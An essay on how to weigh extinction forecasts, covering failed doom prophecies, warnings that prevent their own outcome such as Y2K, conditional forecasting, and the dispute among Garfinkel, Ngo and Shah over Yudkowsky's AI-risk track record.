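A list of extinction prophecies could never include one that came true, but it is still evidence, for the reason Thomas gave. Suppose the list contains 20 prophecies about 20 separate dangers. If each danger had had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million. Such a list would therefore be strong evidence that people who call extinction likely are usually exaggerating.

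Humanity's survival of past predicted catastrophes is much weaker evidence against small risks than against large ones. If each of 20 dangers had a 5% chance of killing everyone, people would survive them all 36% of the time. Someone who gives AI a 5% or 10% chance of causing extinction is making a different claim from a preacher who names the day the world will end. Many of the failed prophecies also came from scripture or numerology, so their failure has little bearing on an argument about how computer systems behave.

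For disasters that people survive, lists of failed doom predictions are also misleading because they leave out the warnings that were right. Before Hurricane Katrina, engineers warned that the levees of New Orleans might fail, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before 2020. A fair base rate would count every serious warning of a disaster, whatever happened next.

An alarm by itself is weak evidence of danger. If somebody always predicts catastrophe, whether or not one is coming, the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger. We would still have to examine the reasons behind the alarm, as we would if nobody had sounded it.

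### Warnings that people act on

Some warnings don't come true because people believed them. Suppose Olga correctly warns that a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody acts, and a 3% chance if governments take precautions. If governments take them, there is a 97% chance that the disaster doesn't happen and Olga looks like an alarmist.

Olga put the risk of disaster at 30% if governments ignored the warning and 3% if they took precautions. Raj said it was 3% either way. Governments took precautions and no disaster happened. Both forecasters had given that outcome a 97% probability, so it favors neither of them. If governments had ignored the warning, a disaster would have favored Olga by 10 to 1, and its absence would have favored Raj by about 1.4 to 1. But once they had acted, nobody could find out what would have happened otherwise. With any pair of conditional forecasts like Olga's,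 only the one whose condition is met can be scored, as in decision markets.

If Olga thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will act, her overall probability of the disaster is 8.4% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%). She can publish that figure along with the two conditional ones, so that nobody unfairly scores the 30% as her overall forecast.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year-2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and other essential services could fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that dealing with the problem cost the United States about $100 billion. When the date came, very little went wrong.

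A US Senate committee put the words "Crisis Averted" in the title of its final report on Y2K. The economist John Quiggin argued instead that much of the effort had been unnecessary, because countries and small organizations that had done little to prepare also had few problems. These cases are a useful comparison because they come close to showing what would have happened elsewhere without the preparation. If each of ten unprepared countries had faced an independent 30% chance of serious disruption, the chance that all ten would escape it would have been less than 3%.

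Countries that spent little on Y2K repairs also had a quiet New Year. Defenders of the repairs say those countries needed fewer of them, because they relied less on computers and much of their software came from foreign suppliers who had already fixed it. Some of the faults were real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The quiet New Year in those low-spending countries is therefore better evidence that much of the local spending elsewhere was wasteful than that the problem was harmless.

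If AI caused human extinction, there would be no unaffected countries for comparison. It is also unclear what "without action" means. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with an asteroid, where forecasters can estimate the chance of impact if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product people will buy. Two people with p(doom) estimates of 3% and 30% could therefore agree about the danger and differ only in how much effort they expect others to put into controlling AI.

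### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) tried to judge Yudkowsky as a catastrophe forecaster by his other predictions. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity", and Garfinkel was concerned that newcomers to the field were adopting this near-certainty of catastrophe on trust. Garfinkel himself put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He argued that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

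The clearest examples date from 1999 to 2008. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought that by default it would lead to human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI surpassing humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing a self-improving program that could soon transform the world without much computing power. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated several later arguments for AI risk.

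The nanotechnology forecast can be fairly tested only on its timing, because the technology could have arrived by 2010 with people still alive to notice. It didn't, so the timing was wrong, and his forecast about his own team was wrong too.

Garfinkel admitted that he chose his examples of Yudkowsky's predictions because they were bad, and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. That would justify listing the failures alongside the successes, but combining two selective lists doesn't show how often Yudkowsky was right. If 60 of a forecaster's 100 bold claims prove right, an admirer and a critic can each fill several pages with examples without telling readers what share were right.

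The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that almost anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record. People with no embarrassing predictions have often made no important ones, so judging people by their misses favors those who keep quiet. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he thought readers should correct for this and still give great weight to Yudkowsky's way of thinking, because the main benefit of trusting someone is learning which ideas to take seriously.

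Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be good at estimating probabilities. He later added that some people are early because they are overconfident and accept an idea before the evidence justifies it. Celebrated early believers will therefore include some who were right for poor reasons. Garfinkel also conceded that the essay had not done enough to support its conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved.

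Much of the argument that followed was about whether exact probabilities matter. Ngo gave an example in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else is 10% sure. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the weight arrives at 20.5% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%). The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought this difference was small compared with the other uncertainties.

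Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the factor could be very large. Preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in the long run only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. That work matters in only one world in 10,000 if doom from AI is 99.99% likely, but in more than half of worlds if doom is less than 50% likely.

Both calculations are right, but they differ in the correction. If we halve a 99.99% chance of doom, as Ngo did with the 90%, the chance of survival rises from 0.01% to about 50%, and nearly all of Shah's enormous factor disappears. So Ngo's approach depends on knowing how far to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, which requires a record like the one Garfinkel was trying to assemble, but with the successes included.

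The basement scenario looks even less plausible now than it did in 2022, because the leading AI systems come from large companies with enormous computing power. Hanson's side of the debate was closer on that point, although he had also praised Cyc, a common-sense reasoning project that Garfinkel considered a dead end.

Yudkowsky's idea that AI might rapidly improve AI looks much better. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories saw a real risk that progress would then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Their statement supports the feedback loop he described, but not his view that it would take few people and computers.

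By early 2022, Yudkowsky and the more cautious Christiano had published their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI reached that level in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky's forecast by at least 2 to 1. The comparison is useful because neither of them could choose the question after seeing the result, but it is a small amount of evidence and concerns the speed of AI progress rather than the danger.

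During the dispute, Garfinkel and Ngo both recommended a post in which Christiano set out where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. In September 2026, Chivers reports, Christiano warned that loss of control was a "meaningful risk". His warning is better evidence than another from Yudkowsky, because Christiano had publicly argued against Yudkowsky's more extreme claims, while Yudkowsky would probably have issued a warning in any case. But a meaningful risk is far from near-certainty, and nothing AI has done since 2022 shows that Yudkowsky was right to be almost sure.
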